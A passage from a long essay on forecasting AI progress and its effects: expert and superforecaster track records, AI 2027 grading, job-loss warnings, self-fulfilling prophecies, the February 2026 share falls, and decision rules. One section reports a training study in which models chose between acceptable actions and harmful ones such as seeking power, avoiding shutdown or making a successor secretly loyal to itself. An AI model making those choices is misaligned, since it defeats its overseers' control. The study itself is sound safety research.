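The failed predictions are weaker evidence against the arrival of human-level AI than they seem. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of it that falls due will fail, whether the technology is two years away or two hundred. A prediction made in 2012 that it was 15 to 25 years away does not fall due until between 2027 and 2037. The failed predictions do show that an expert's confident date deserves wide error bars when little else supports it.

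Armstrong and Sotala also explain why experts might be bad at forecasting AI. Experts tend to do well at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, but nobody gets feedback on when a machine that has never existed will arrive. Experts are also better at predicting progress that comes from steady work than progress that needs a new idea. We should therefore expect better forecasts of agents' test scores next year than of the year when agents can do every job.

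### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a fairer comparison, because 169 experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for a shared set of questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 of 172 questions to come due.

The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. Language models also did better than most participants expected on three other tests. Across all four, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

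The superforecasters' errors on the four results are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because one unexpected improvement in language models would raise all four scores. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but that calculation wrongly assumes the results were independent.

The same people expected too much of green technology, so forecasters don't consistently underestimate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

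Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

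The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about the long-term future. This means the results don't help in choosing between the experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

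### How enthusiasts did in 2025

People who expect AI to advance quickly have a different record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers, examines 421 people's answers to a survey. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025.

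| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
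| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the five technical tests, these forecasters were almost exactly right twice, too cautious twice and too optimistic once. Their errors were larger on revenue, which was nearly double the forecast, and on public concern, which rose about a ninth as much as they expected. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

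The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

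### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, to grade them. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace during 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Scores on software tests rose much less than predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. An outsider, wingspan, had already noted a delay that July in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025).

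In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace, with 75% as a working figure. An event that the story places two years after publication would take about 3.1 years at 65% of that pace (2 / 0.65) and about 2.7 years at 75%, a difference of only about five months.

The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they counted them. To their credit, they averaged the 2025 predictions by category, which gave a lower figure than the simple average of the individual predictions (75%) or the median (84%). Nearly half of those predictions were about computing power, so that category heavily influences both of the higher figures. In August, however, they dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench, so some of the apparent improvement may come from that change.

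The forecasters also had to judge how much AI was speeding up research, which nobody measures well. One of them told readers in a reply that they had overestimated this speed-up at the start of 2025. Their forecast for the end of the year was therefore too high, even though AI increasingly helped researchers during the year, and he thinks the grade is arguably too harsh.

Even if all the story's predictions for 2025 were correct, that would be little evidence for its most important claim, that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research, because critics who expect agents to remain a normal technology also expected better test scores. The AI Futures Project itself expects that, even at the end of 2026, it will be hard to say with confidence whether such an acceleration will begin in 2027.

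The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, also grades its own predictions. Among 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for long shots but poor for near-certainties, so we can't assess calibration when predictions come without probabilities.

### Dates that move later

Forecasters on the site Metaculus can update their estimates at any time. As of February 2026, they gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard*. At the end of 2024, both dates were about two years earlier. They moved later during a year in which the best score on FrontierMath rose from 24% to about 41%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also moved later in 2025, then slightly earlier in 2026.

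Forecasters should often move a predicted date later simply because time has passed, so a later date isn't necessarily an admission of error. Suppose somebody thinks general AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. Her median arrival date is always between six and seven years away. Each year without general AI moves that date a year later, even though she has learned nothing that would change her 10% estimate.

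The Metaculus forecast moved by somewhat more than a year for each year that passed, so its forecasters probably changed their minds about something. They may have come to trust benchmarks less. Ege Erdil, who helped write *The future of AI is already written*, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, and Epoch AI explains that he differs from forecasters with earlier dates mainly over how much benchmarks reveal. Test scores can therefore rise sharply without changing his forecast. His view also shows that someone can think full automation is inevitable and still expect it to take a long time.

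Forecasters' dates moved later during 2025, but over a six-year period they moved much earlier. According to the same scorecard, the typical expert's date was roughly 2060 at the start of that period.

### The warning about office jobs

Amodei first warned in May 2025 that half of all entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, compares the warning with the findings of Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory. In July 2026, McCrory reported no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among people whose jobs include many tasks that customers use Claude to automate.

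McCrory's evidence counts against the idea that AI is already replacing office workers on a large scale. It doesn't show that Amodei was wrong, because the five years he gave run until May 2030. He also said what AI "could" do, without giving a probability. His emphasis has since shifted. In May 2026 he suggested that workers might become far more productive by concentrating on the tenth of a job that AI can't do, but by June he was again warning of lasting job losses.

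We can estimate how much the evidence so far should change a reader's mind. Suppose she started with a 50% credence that unemployment would reach 10% in Amodei's period, and thought it equally likely to do so in any month from June 2026 to May 2030. By the end of November 2026, six of those 48 months had passed without it. Her credence should fall to

(0.5 × 42/48) / (0.5 × 42/48 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

If she had expected steadily rising unemployment beforehand, it should fall further, because there has been little sign of that either.

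McCrory attributes the lack of job losses to the unevenness of AI's abilities. He found no occupation in the official American list in which Claude handles every task. But an employer can cut a team of ten to seven without automating every task. McCrory also forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the next year, which readers can check in July 2027.

Young workers may be having a harder time than the overall figures suggest. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to show that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. This is compatible with McCrory's result, because a graduate who works in a café instead of becoming a junior programmer is still employed and does not count as exposed.

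The payroll study is more relevant to Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs than the national unemployment rate is. But the 13% drop it found is much smaller than the half in his claim, and higher interest rates or the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom could explain some of that drop.

### Too slow on capability, too fast on effects?

These results might suggest that forecasters underestimate what AI systems will be able to do and overestimate their effects. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly thinks models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect advanced AI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later.

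The first half of the rule fits the 2022 participants. It also fits an influential forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when computing would be cheap enough to train transformative AI. According to a review by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates produce gains of about fourfold and more than 200-fold, respectively.

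Enthusiasts did not underestimate progress as the superforecasters did. Respondents to the 2025 survey were about right on average, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. If a reader already expects superintelligence in 2027, the superforecasters' surprise at the result of a mathematics contest is no reason for her to move that date earlier.

The evidence supports the second half of the rule less well. Revenue is an effect of AI on the world, and even enthusiasts underestimated it by half. They overestimated public concern, and the forecasts about jobs are still unresolved. One possible explanation is that a company can buy access to an agent in an afternoon but may need years to reorganise its work around it, so spending changes before employment does. That would fit both the revenue figures and McCrory's findings, but two or three results are too few to establish it.

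Most of the forecasts that people have been able to check are about AI capability, because it is easier to measure than economic effects. Researchers can score a model on a mathematics test within days, while economists may argue for years over why a graduate can't find work.

### Correcting one's own confidence

A reader can use these records to adjust her own probabilities, but the size of the adjustment depends on how much independent evidence they contain. Suppose she has been giving about 10% to rapid advances in AI, much as the superforecasters did. At first she is 80% sure that her estimates are well calibrated, and allows a 20% chance that the events she rates at 10% really happen 40% of the time. (These numbers are illustrative.)

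Then four such advances happen. If she treats them as a single surprise, because they had a common cause, the two possibilities become equally likely:

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

The next time she would say 10%, she should say 25%, halfway between 10% and 40%. If she treats them as four independent surprises, she becomes almost certain that she has been too cautious and should say about 40%. In this case the truth is probably nearer to 25%.

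Professional forecasters make similar corrections. In 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, used a model that gave a median date of December 2028 for an AI that could outperform the best programmers. He distrusted the model and chose 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. He doesn't fully trust the new model either, so his latest forecast is later than its estimate, but the gap is smaller because he and his colleagues have tested it more thoroughly. His colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of automated coding by January 2030 from the 70% given by his own version of the model to 60%. Both men's latest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

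### Choosing what to compare agents with

Before using any record of past cases, a reader has to decide which of them resemble the present one. Forecasters call those cases a reference class. Armstrong and Sotala call predictions based on a reference class the "outside view", because they rely on what happened in those cases rather than on the details of the present one.

Agents might be ordinary software, or a general-purpose technology that changes many industries, as electricity did. Or they might have no real precedent, because no earlier machine could do the work of the people who were supposed to adapt to it. The table applies each of these classes to Amodei's warning that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear by May 2030, using illustrative probabilities.

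| Agents as | Past cases | Chance that half the jobs go by May 2030 | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Spreadsheets, accounting packages | 1% | Those programs needed somebody to operate them |
| A general-purpose technology | Steam power, electricity, computers | 5% | Factory owners had to install electric motors, while firms can reach an agent over the internet |
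| Something without precedent | None | 30% | No past case can show whether 30% is reasonable |

A reader who is unsure can weight the classes. If she gives them 30%, 50% and 20%, her probability is

0.3 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 8.8%.

About two thirds of this total comes from the last class, to which she gave the least weight. If she raises its weight to 40% and lowers the others to 20% and 40%, the total rises to 14.2%. If she drops it and gives the first two 40% and 60%, the total falls to 3.4%. Two people who agree about every past technology could therefore reach estimates for agents that differ by a factor of four, because they weight the classes differently.

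Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a historical comparison by asking whether its conclusion would still hold if history had gone slightly differently in some way the comparison ignores. The comparison between AI agents and electricity, which spread slowly, is a good one to test. If manufacturers could have copied electric motors for almost nothing and installed them overnight, factories would surely have changed sooner, though their owners would still have had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. The comparison is therefore more useful for predicting how long a hospital will take to reorganise than how long a software company will take to buy agents.

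The best reference class also depends on the question. For next year's test scores, the history of the same test is a good guide, since extending trends did as well as anyone in the 2022 tournament. For office jobs, electricity and computers seem more relevant than a trend in test scores. For a world in which agents can do every job, there may be no suitable class at all. Calling agents unprecedented removes one reason for a low probability, but a high one still requires evidence about what agents can do and what employers are doing with them.

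## Forecasts that change what they predict

When we score a weather forecast, we assume it had no effect on the weather. We can't always assume this about forecasts of AI agents, because investors, engineers and legislators read them and may act on them. What people do in response to a forecast sometimes helps it come true or causes it to fail.

### Merton's bank

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagines a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it can't repay its depositors, so they queue to withdraw their savings. Because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, this one fails by the end of the next day. Merton calls the rumour a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. Afterwards, whoever started the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof that he was right.

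The opposite is a self-defeating prediction, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy". It changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. Neither happens in astronomy, he notes, because predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit.

A little algebra shows what this does to accuracy. Let p be the probability that a forecaster publishes, and f(p) the chance of the event once people have reacted. Her forecast is accurate only if

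f(p) = p.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that criminals will trick a certain firm's payroll agent next year, and the firm adds more checks the higher p is. As an illustration, let the actual probability after she publishes be f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p. If she publishes 50%, which was accurate before she published it, the chance falls to 30%. If she publishes 36%, the chance falls to about 36%, so her forecast is accurate.

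In Merton's example of a bank run, two very different forecasts could both be accurate. If everyone hears that the bank has a 1% chance of failing, they leave their money in it and it almost certainly survives, but if they hear 95%, they withdraw it and the bank almost certainly fails. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record even though her forecasts caused the failures she predicted.

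### How belief attracts money and precautions

A prediction that AI agents will replace most workers can help bring this about by attracting investment. Investors who believe it bid up the shares of companies that build agents. A company that sells 10 million new shares at $150 instead of $100 raises an extra $500 million, which it can spend on computing power and engineers. Its agents then improve sooner. Companies that build tools for workers may struggle to raise money or hire, because investors and engineers expect agents to replace the people who would use those tools.

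Forecasts that AI will take people's income may help fund its development. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper with analysis and prose by AI agents, argues that people who fear losing their income to AI buy AI shares as partial insurance. This would raise the shares' price and could distort the development of AI. The argument is theoretical, and ordinary hopes of profit could also explain high prices.

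A warning can also prevent what it predicts by prompting precautions. If a firm is warned about payroll thefts and has a clerk approve large payments, the thefts may never happen, and the clerk's time may look like a waste of money.

However, belief and money can't make an impossible machine possible. Enthusiasm for molecular manufacturing, for example, didn't change how atoms fit together. Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy also requires the belief to be false at first. If competition would have produced fully substituting agents anyway, the belief that they are inevitable doesn't meet that definition and only makes them arrive sooner.

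### The share-price falls of February 2026

Citrini Research published its fictional memo about an AI-driven crisis on Sunday 22 February 2026. On Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 1.7%. Shares in many of the companies named in the memo fell much further. The table draws on The Daily Upside's *Hypothetical AI Doomsday Scenario Lights Up Wall Street’s HALO Trade* (2026), Barchart, and Vlastelica and Ford's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*.

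| Company | Fall on 23 February | Possible causes besides the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Capital One (cards) | More than 8% | New tariffs, general fear of AI |
| American Express (cards) | 7.2% | The same |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | 6.6% | The same |
| Mastercard (cards) | More than 5% | The same |
| Visa (cards), Uber (rides and delivery) | More than 4% | The same |
| KKR, Blackstone (private investment) | At least 6% | A rival fund manager had restricted withdrawals |
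| Workday, DocuSign (software) | More than 6% | A bank had downgraded the shares |
| IBM (computing) | 13% | A new use for Anthropic's coding agent |

IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000, but the likely cause was a blog post by Anthropic. The post said Claude Code could help modernise software written in COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. *Stock Market Update* (2026), published at midday, linked the share price falls at KKR and Blackstone to news that the fund manager Blue Owl was limiting how much money its investors could take out.

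Investors across the market also had other worries. President Trump had just raised a new worldwide tariff from 10% to 15% and was considering a strike on Iran. CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) put tariffs first and fear of AI second, and did not mention Citrini. Investors had also feared AI before the memo appeared. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold companies that AI might harm. *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (Westbrook, 2026) reports that an index of American software shares was already down 24% for the year.

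### Did the memo contain any news?

In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economist Noah Smith distinguishes the memo from Anthropic's announcement about COBOL, which gave investors new information about what a model could do. He doubts that the analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had never considered AI until a blogger named those companies. He is more suspicious about DoorDash, arguing that programmers could easily have copied its app before AI and that its profits come from being first and having so many customers and drivers. He concludes that traders got scared and all sold the shares the memo mentioned.

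In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman also finds opinion in the memo but no new facts. He compares it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners who were already anxious about the economy and the approach of war. He thinks tariffs and Iran had made investors similarly nervous. He says only that the memo "may have played a role", because it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day.

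A document without new facts can still give traders a reason to sell. A trader who had long known that agents might avoid card fees could see that millions of people were now reading about it, and sell before they did. Similarly, a depositor who trusts her bank may still join the queue because she fears that other depositors will withdraw their money first.

### What we can attribute to the memo

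Economists usually estimate the effect of news on a share's price by subtracting the change they would have expected without it. At midday on 23 February, American Express was down 7.6% and the S&P 500 about 1.0%, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. But financial companies as a group were down 3.4%, only 4.2 points less than American Express. Neither comparison is clearly right, because the memo may have pulled down the other financial companies too.

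The textbook chapter *Event Studies* explains that the method also requires that no other important news arrive at the same time. Here, other important news clearly did. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) adds that the usual estimates are especially misleading when markets are volatile.

The timing doesn't settle the matter either. Traders had all of Sunday to read the memo, yet the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose, which surprised Sosnick (*Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, 2026). On Tuesday the Dow regained 0.8%, but American Express fell another 0.3% (Trading Economics, *US Stocks Decline on Week Start*, 2026). If Monday's selling had been pure panic, we might have expected the card companies to recover quickly, though one day is a short time to judge.

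The memo probably contributed to the falls in the card and delivery companies' shares, since it named them and they fell much further than the market. Nobody can say how much of those falls it caused. There is no good reason to blame it for IBM's fall, and little reason to blame it for most of the fall in the S&P 500.

The falls also did very little to make the memo's story come true. A lower share price for DoorDash doesn't create an agent that can order dinner. A long slump could make borrowing harder for software companies and push them to dismiss staff, but one bad Monday wouldn't. Citrini Research presented the memo as a warning and, according to TechTarget's *Is Citrini Research's dark AI future a given?*, ended it by telling readers that society still has time to be proactive. If governments prepare better for job losses because of the memo, it will have helped to prevent the crisis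 it describes.

### Why recruit for something inevitable?

Barnett and colleagues say that full automation is inevitable, yet their company recruits engineers to bring it about. Drago sees a contradiction here, because people who truly thought their cause inevitable would have no need to work for it. He gives two earlier examples: Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start it, and Calvin, who taught that God had already chosen whom to save but kept preaching.

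People can speed up an outcome they can't prevent. A patient who will recover in two weeks without treatment may still take a drug that cures her in three days. Barnett and colleagues ask engineers only to speed up full automation, so they aren't contradicting themselves. Their interest in recruiting doesn't make their claim false either.

Even if this reply is right, people's choices still affect the date. If an engineer can bring full automation forward by joining Mechanize, she can also leave the date unchanged by refusing, or delay it by working on something else. Suppose the company's efforts would move the date from 2046 to 2045. Barnett and colleagues would welcome getting cures a year earlier, but another year before full automation would also help safety researchers and workers who need time to retrain.

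An engineer therefore can't excuse herself by saying that it would have happened anyway. Even if full automation was coming regardless, she helped it arrive a year sooner. Her influence may be tiny if someone equally able would have replaced her, but it is larger if talent is as scarce as Drago thinks.

Drago's objection is more convincing as a point about persuasion. An engineer who would rather build tools for workers may give up if she believes agents are bound to win. If enough engineers give up, the tools will be worse, and their failure will seem to confirm the prediction.

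Merton describes a similar circle. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. The exclusion left many Black workers with few other jobs, so some did break strikes. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions later admitted Black workers. Testing such a belief requires people to stop acting on it. For AI, that would mean giving tools as much money and talent as agents for several years and seeing whether agents still became dominant.

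### When a heeded warning looks false

When people act on a warning and prevent some of the harm it predicted, there is less evidence that the warning was right. Lazar's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of algorithmic discrimination, in which software that helps decide who gets, say, a job or a loan treats some groups unfairly. The harm so far has been smaller than someone who had read the research might have feared. Lazar thinks this is because the researchers exposed the biases early, proposed ways to reduce them and argued against using systems that nobody could fix. If so, the smaller harm doesn't show that they exaggerated.

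Small harm is what we would expect if a warning was sound and people heeded it, but also if it was never sound. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% credence that a warning is sound. She thinks there is an 80% chance of little harm if it is sound and people take precautions, and a 95% chance if it is unsound. (These numbers are illustrative.) After seeing little harm, her credence should be

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%.

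She has learned almost nothing. If nobody had taken precautions, and the chance of little harm would then have been only 10% if the warning was sound, her credence that it was sound would fall to about 10%. We therefore need to know how people responded to a warning before we hold its apparent failure against the person who gave it.

Anyone whose forecast fails can also claim that the warning prevented the harm. Lazar doesn't measure how much discrimination the researchers prevented, so his example is plausible but unproven. A sceptic can ask who took which precautions, and whether they took them early enough to make a difference. A sceptic can also compare firms that took precautions with firms that didn't, or run the original software on old applications and count its unfair decisions.

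Such checks can show that a warning really was wrong. Some writers feared that personalised advertising would let technology companies control people like puppets. Lazar thinks they believed too much of what advertisers claimed, because studies have found that the advertising has modest effects, if any. Those studies tested the advertising's effects directly, so we don't have to guess whether precautions prevented the harm.

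### What a condition can and cannot fix

Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by stating what they assume about people's reactions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, such as Brendan Halstead's 60% chance of automated coding by January 2030, assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible. If governments halt the training of new models in 2028 and automated coding hasn't arrived by 2030, that doesn't count against his forecast, because its assumption didn't hold.

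But it hasn't succeeded either, and nobody will ever be able to score it. We can't observe the 2030 in which governments did nothing. A forecaster who wants a score in every case can give a probability for each possibility. For illustration, suppose that she puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%, and the chance of automated coding by 2030 at 60% without one and 20% with one. Her overall probability is

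0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 50%.

In 2030 we can score the 50%, the 25%, and whichever of the other two figures applies. The remaining one will stay untested.

The condition also has to be precise. A forecaster whose date passes could use Anthropic's six-week delay as an excuse, because it is a deliberate slowdown, even though it involves only one company. She would be easier to hold to account if she had said in advance what would count, such as only a six-month pause by all the leading companies.

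Even a well-calibrated conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose governments slow AI down only after a frightening accident. Then the futures without a slowdown will mostly be ones where agents behaved well, so a forecaster could correctly say that disaster is unlikely if nobody slows AI down. Ignoring a frightening accident could still be dangerous, so governments deciding how to respond need to know what would happen if they did nothing after it.

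### AI models that learn from stories about AI

Forecasts about AI might also influence the AI itself, because language models learn from text people have written, including stories in which machines deceive their makers. Amodei worries, for example, that a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI.

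Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes it far smaller than the leading models. The researchers trained four versions on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words:

- an ordinary version, trained on unfiltered text, mostly from the web
- a filtered version, without most of the text about AI
- a version with extra documents about AI systems that misbehave, making up about 1% of its training text
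- a version with the same proportion of extra documents about AI systems that behave well

They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action that would help the AI gain power or avoid shutdown. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model itself. The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect would carry over to unfamiliar situations.

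| Version | Harmful choices, situations covered by the extra documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra misbehaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the stories of misbehaviour had a small effect that did not. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so 51% is weak evidence that the model had learned to prefer misbehaviour. The filtered version's lower scores suggest that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, but the filter removed neutral text about AI as well as frightening stories, so we can't tell which kind was responsible.

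Companies train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did something similar and instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary version still made the harmful choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on extra stories of good behaviour. Surprisingly, the version trained on extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the ordinary one. Early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away, though some models given such stories only near the end of their first stage of training remained worse than the ordinary version.

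These results come from small models choosing between two written answers. The models could not carry out long tasks, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent with access to a company's computers would do. The researchers also couldn't afford to repeat each training run, and their later training was much simpler than the leading companies'.

The experiment gives people who write grim scenarios little reason to stop publishing them. Adding the helpful documents, many of which described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, worked much better than removing text about AI. A developer who worries about what a model will learn from *AI 2027* could therefore leave the story in the training data and add others in which the AI faces the same choice and stays loyal to people.

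## Choosing and revising without knowing which future will come

Governments, firms and workers have to make many decisions about AI agents, including whether to wait, before they know which vision of the future is right. For example, a developer might add stories of loyal AI systems to a model's training text, which takes little effort and is meant to guard against a danger that may never arise.

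### Three futures and three policies

Suppose a government is considering three policies: doing nothing; making reversible preparations, such as training inspectors and planning income support that it may never have to pay; or halting the development of more capable agents. The table gives an illustrative loss for each policy in three futures, each defined by what would happen if nobody intervened. Larger numbers are worse.

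| | Slow progress | Fast and good | Fast and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reversible preparation | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Full halt | 40 | 60 | 10 |

Preparation results in a loss of 5 even if the government never needs it. The loss from a halt is largest in the fast and good future, because people would miss out on new cures and wealth.

Let p be the probability of the bad future, and suppose the other two are equally likely. We get the expected loss of each policy by weighting its losses by their probabilities:

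doing nothing: 100p

preparation: 5(1 − p) + 40p = 5 + 35p

full halt: 50(1 − p) + 10p = 50 − 40p

If p is the chance of the bad future, preparation beats doing nothing when 5 + 35p is less than 100p, so p must be above 5/65, or about 8%. Preparation beats a halt when 5 + 35p is less than 50 − 40p, where 50 is the average of 40 and 60, so p must be below 45/75, or 60%. Two ministers who put the chance of the bad future at 15% and 45% can therefore both support preparation.

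When the probability is near a threshold, choosing the wrong option adds little expected loss. If p is 7%, the expected loss is 7.45 for preparing and 7 for doing nothing, so a government that wrongly prepares adds only 0.45 to its expected loss.

A government that distrusts all such probabilities can use minimax regret instead. Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for the future that arrives. In the bad future, for example, doing nothing leads to a loss of 100 and the best policy, a halt, leads to a loss of 10, so the regret from doing nothing is 100 − 10 = 90.

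| | Slow progress | Fast and good | Fast and bad | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Reversible preparation | 5 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Full halt | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is again preparation. But the rule doesn't use probabilities, so it would select preparation even if the bad future had a one-in-a-million chance.

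### How one number can change the answer

Now suppose that preparation works badly, so its loss in the bad future is 80 instead of 40. Its expected loss becomes 5 + 75p. Preparation then beats doing nothing only if p is above 20%, and beats a halt only if p is below about 39%. A government that puts the chance of the bad future at 10% should switch from preparing to doing nothing, while one that puts it at 50% should switch to a halt. People who agree about the danger may therefore still disagree about policy because they disagree about whether preparation would work.

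Minimax regret now selects the halt, because the largest regret from preparing has risen to 70. If the bad future has a 30% chance, preparing still has the lowest expected loss, so the two rules conflict. Minimax regret suits someone who has no trust in the 30% figure, while expected loss is the better rule when some evidence supports it.

Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes other rules for choosing without known probabilities. Wald's rule selects the policy with the least bad worst case, and Laplace's treats all the futures as equally likely. Both select preparation in the original table. After the change, Laplace's rule still does, but Wald's selects the halt. A government should settle on a rule before it sees the results, or it may pick the one that favours the policy it already wanted.

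### Scenario planning at Shell

The loss table starts from a given list of futures. In the early 1970s, Wack and other planners at the oil company Shell developed a way to choose which futures to consider, which he describes in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). It was an alternative to Shell's computerised planning system, which covered only the next six years and was based on the assumption that the future would be much like the past.

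The planners began by separating what was predetermined from what was uncertain. If heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, we know the towns downstream will flood within days, even though we can't predict next month's rain. They then studied what each important group wanted. Importers expected Middle Eastern countries to keep pumping more oil. But exporters with huge reserves, such as Saudi Arabia, couldn't usefully spend much more money, and those that needed the money, such as Indonesia, had smaller reserves. The planners concluded that exporters would limit production and prices would rise.

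The planners' first scenarios, in 1971, combined obvious uncertainties such as high or low economic growth, and managers didn't know how to use them. In 1972 the planners added a scenario in which the oil business carried on as usual, and worked out what it would require. Companies would have to make large discoveries in every region at once, exporters would have to sell whatever importers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. The planners called this the "three-miracles" scenario, and it showed managers how much they had taken for granted in their existing plans.

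In 1973 the planners also wrote "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. The Arab oil embargo began that October.

According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), Shell's planners wanted their scenarios to be plausible rather than probable. This lets a manager ask what the company would do if a story came true without first deciding how likely it is. However, deciding which stories are plausible still requires some judgement of probability. Wack's team was also sure by 1973 that oil prices would rise sharply, though not when, how far, or how governments would respond. Its best-known success therefore came partly from a correct forecast.

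The number of scenarios matters too. Shell began with sets of six or seven, which were hard to remember. It later used three, but managers tended to treat the middle one as the best guess. Since 1989 it has normally used two.

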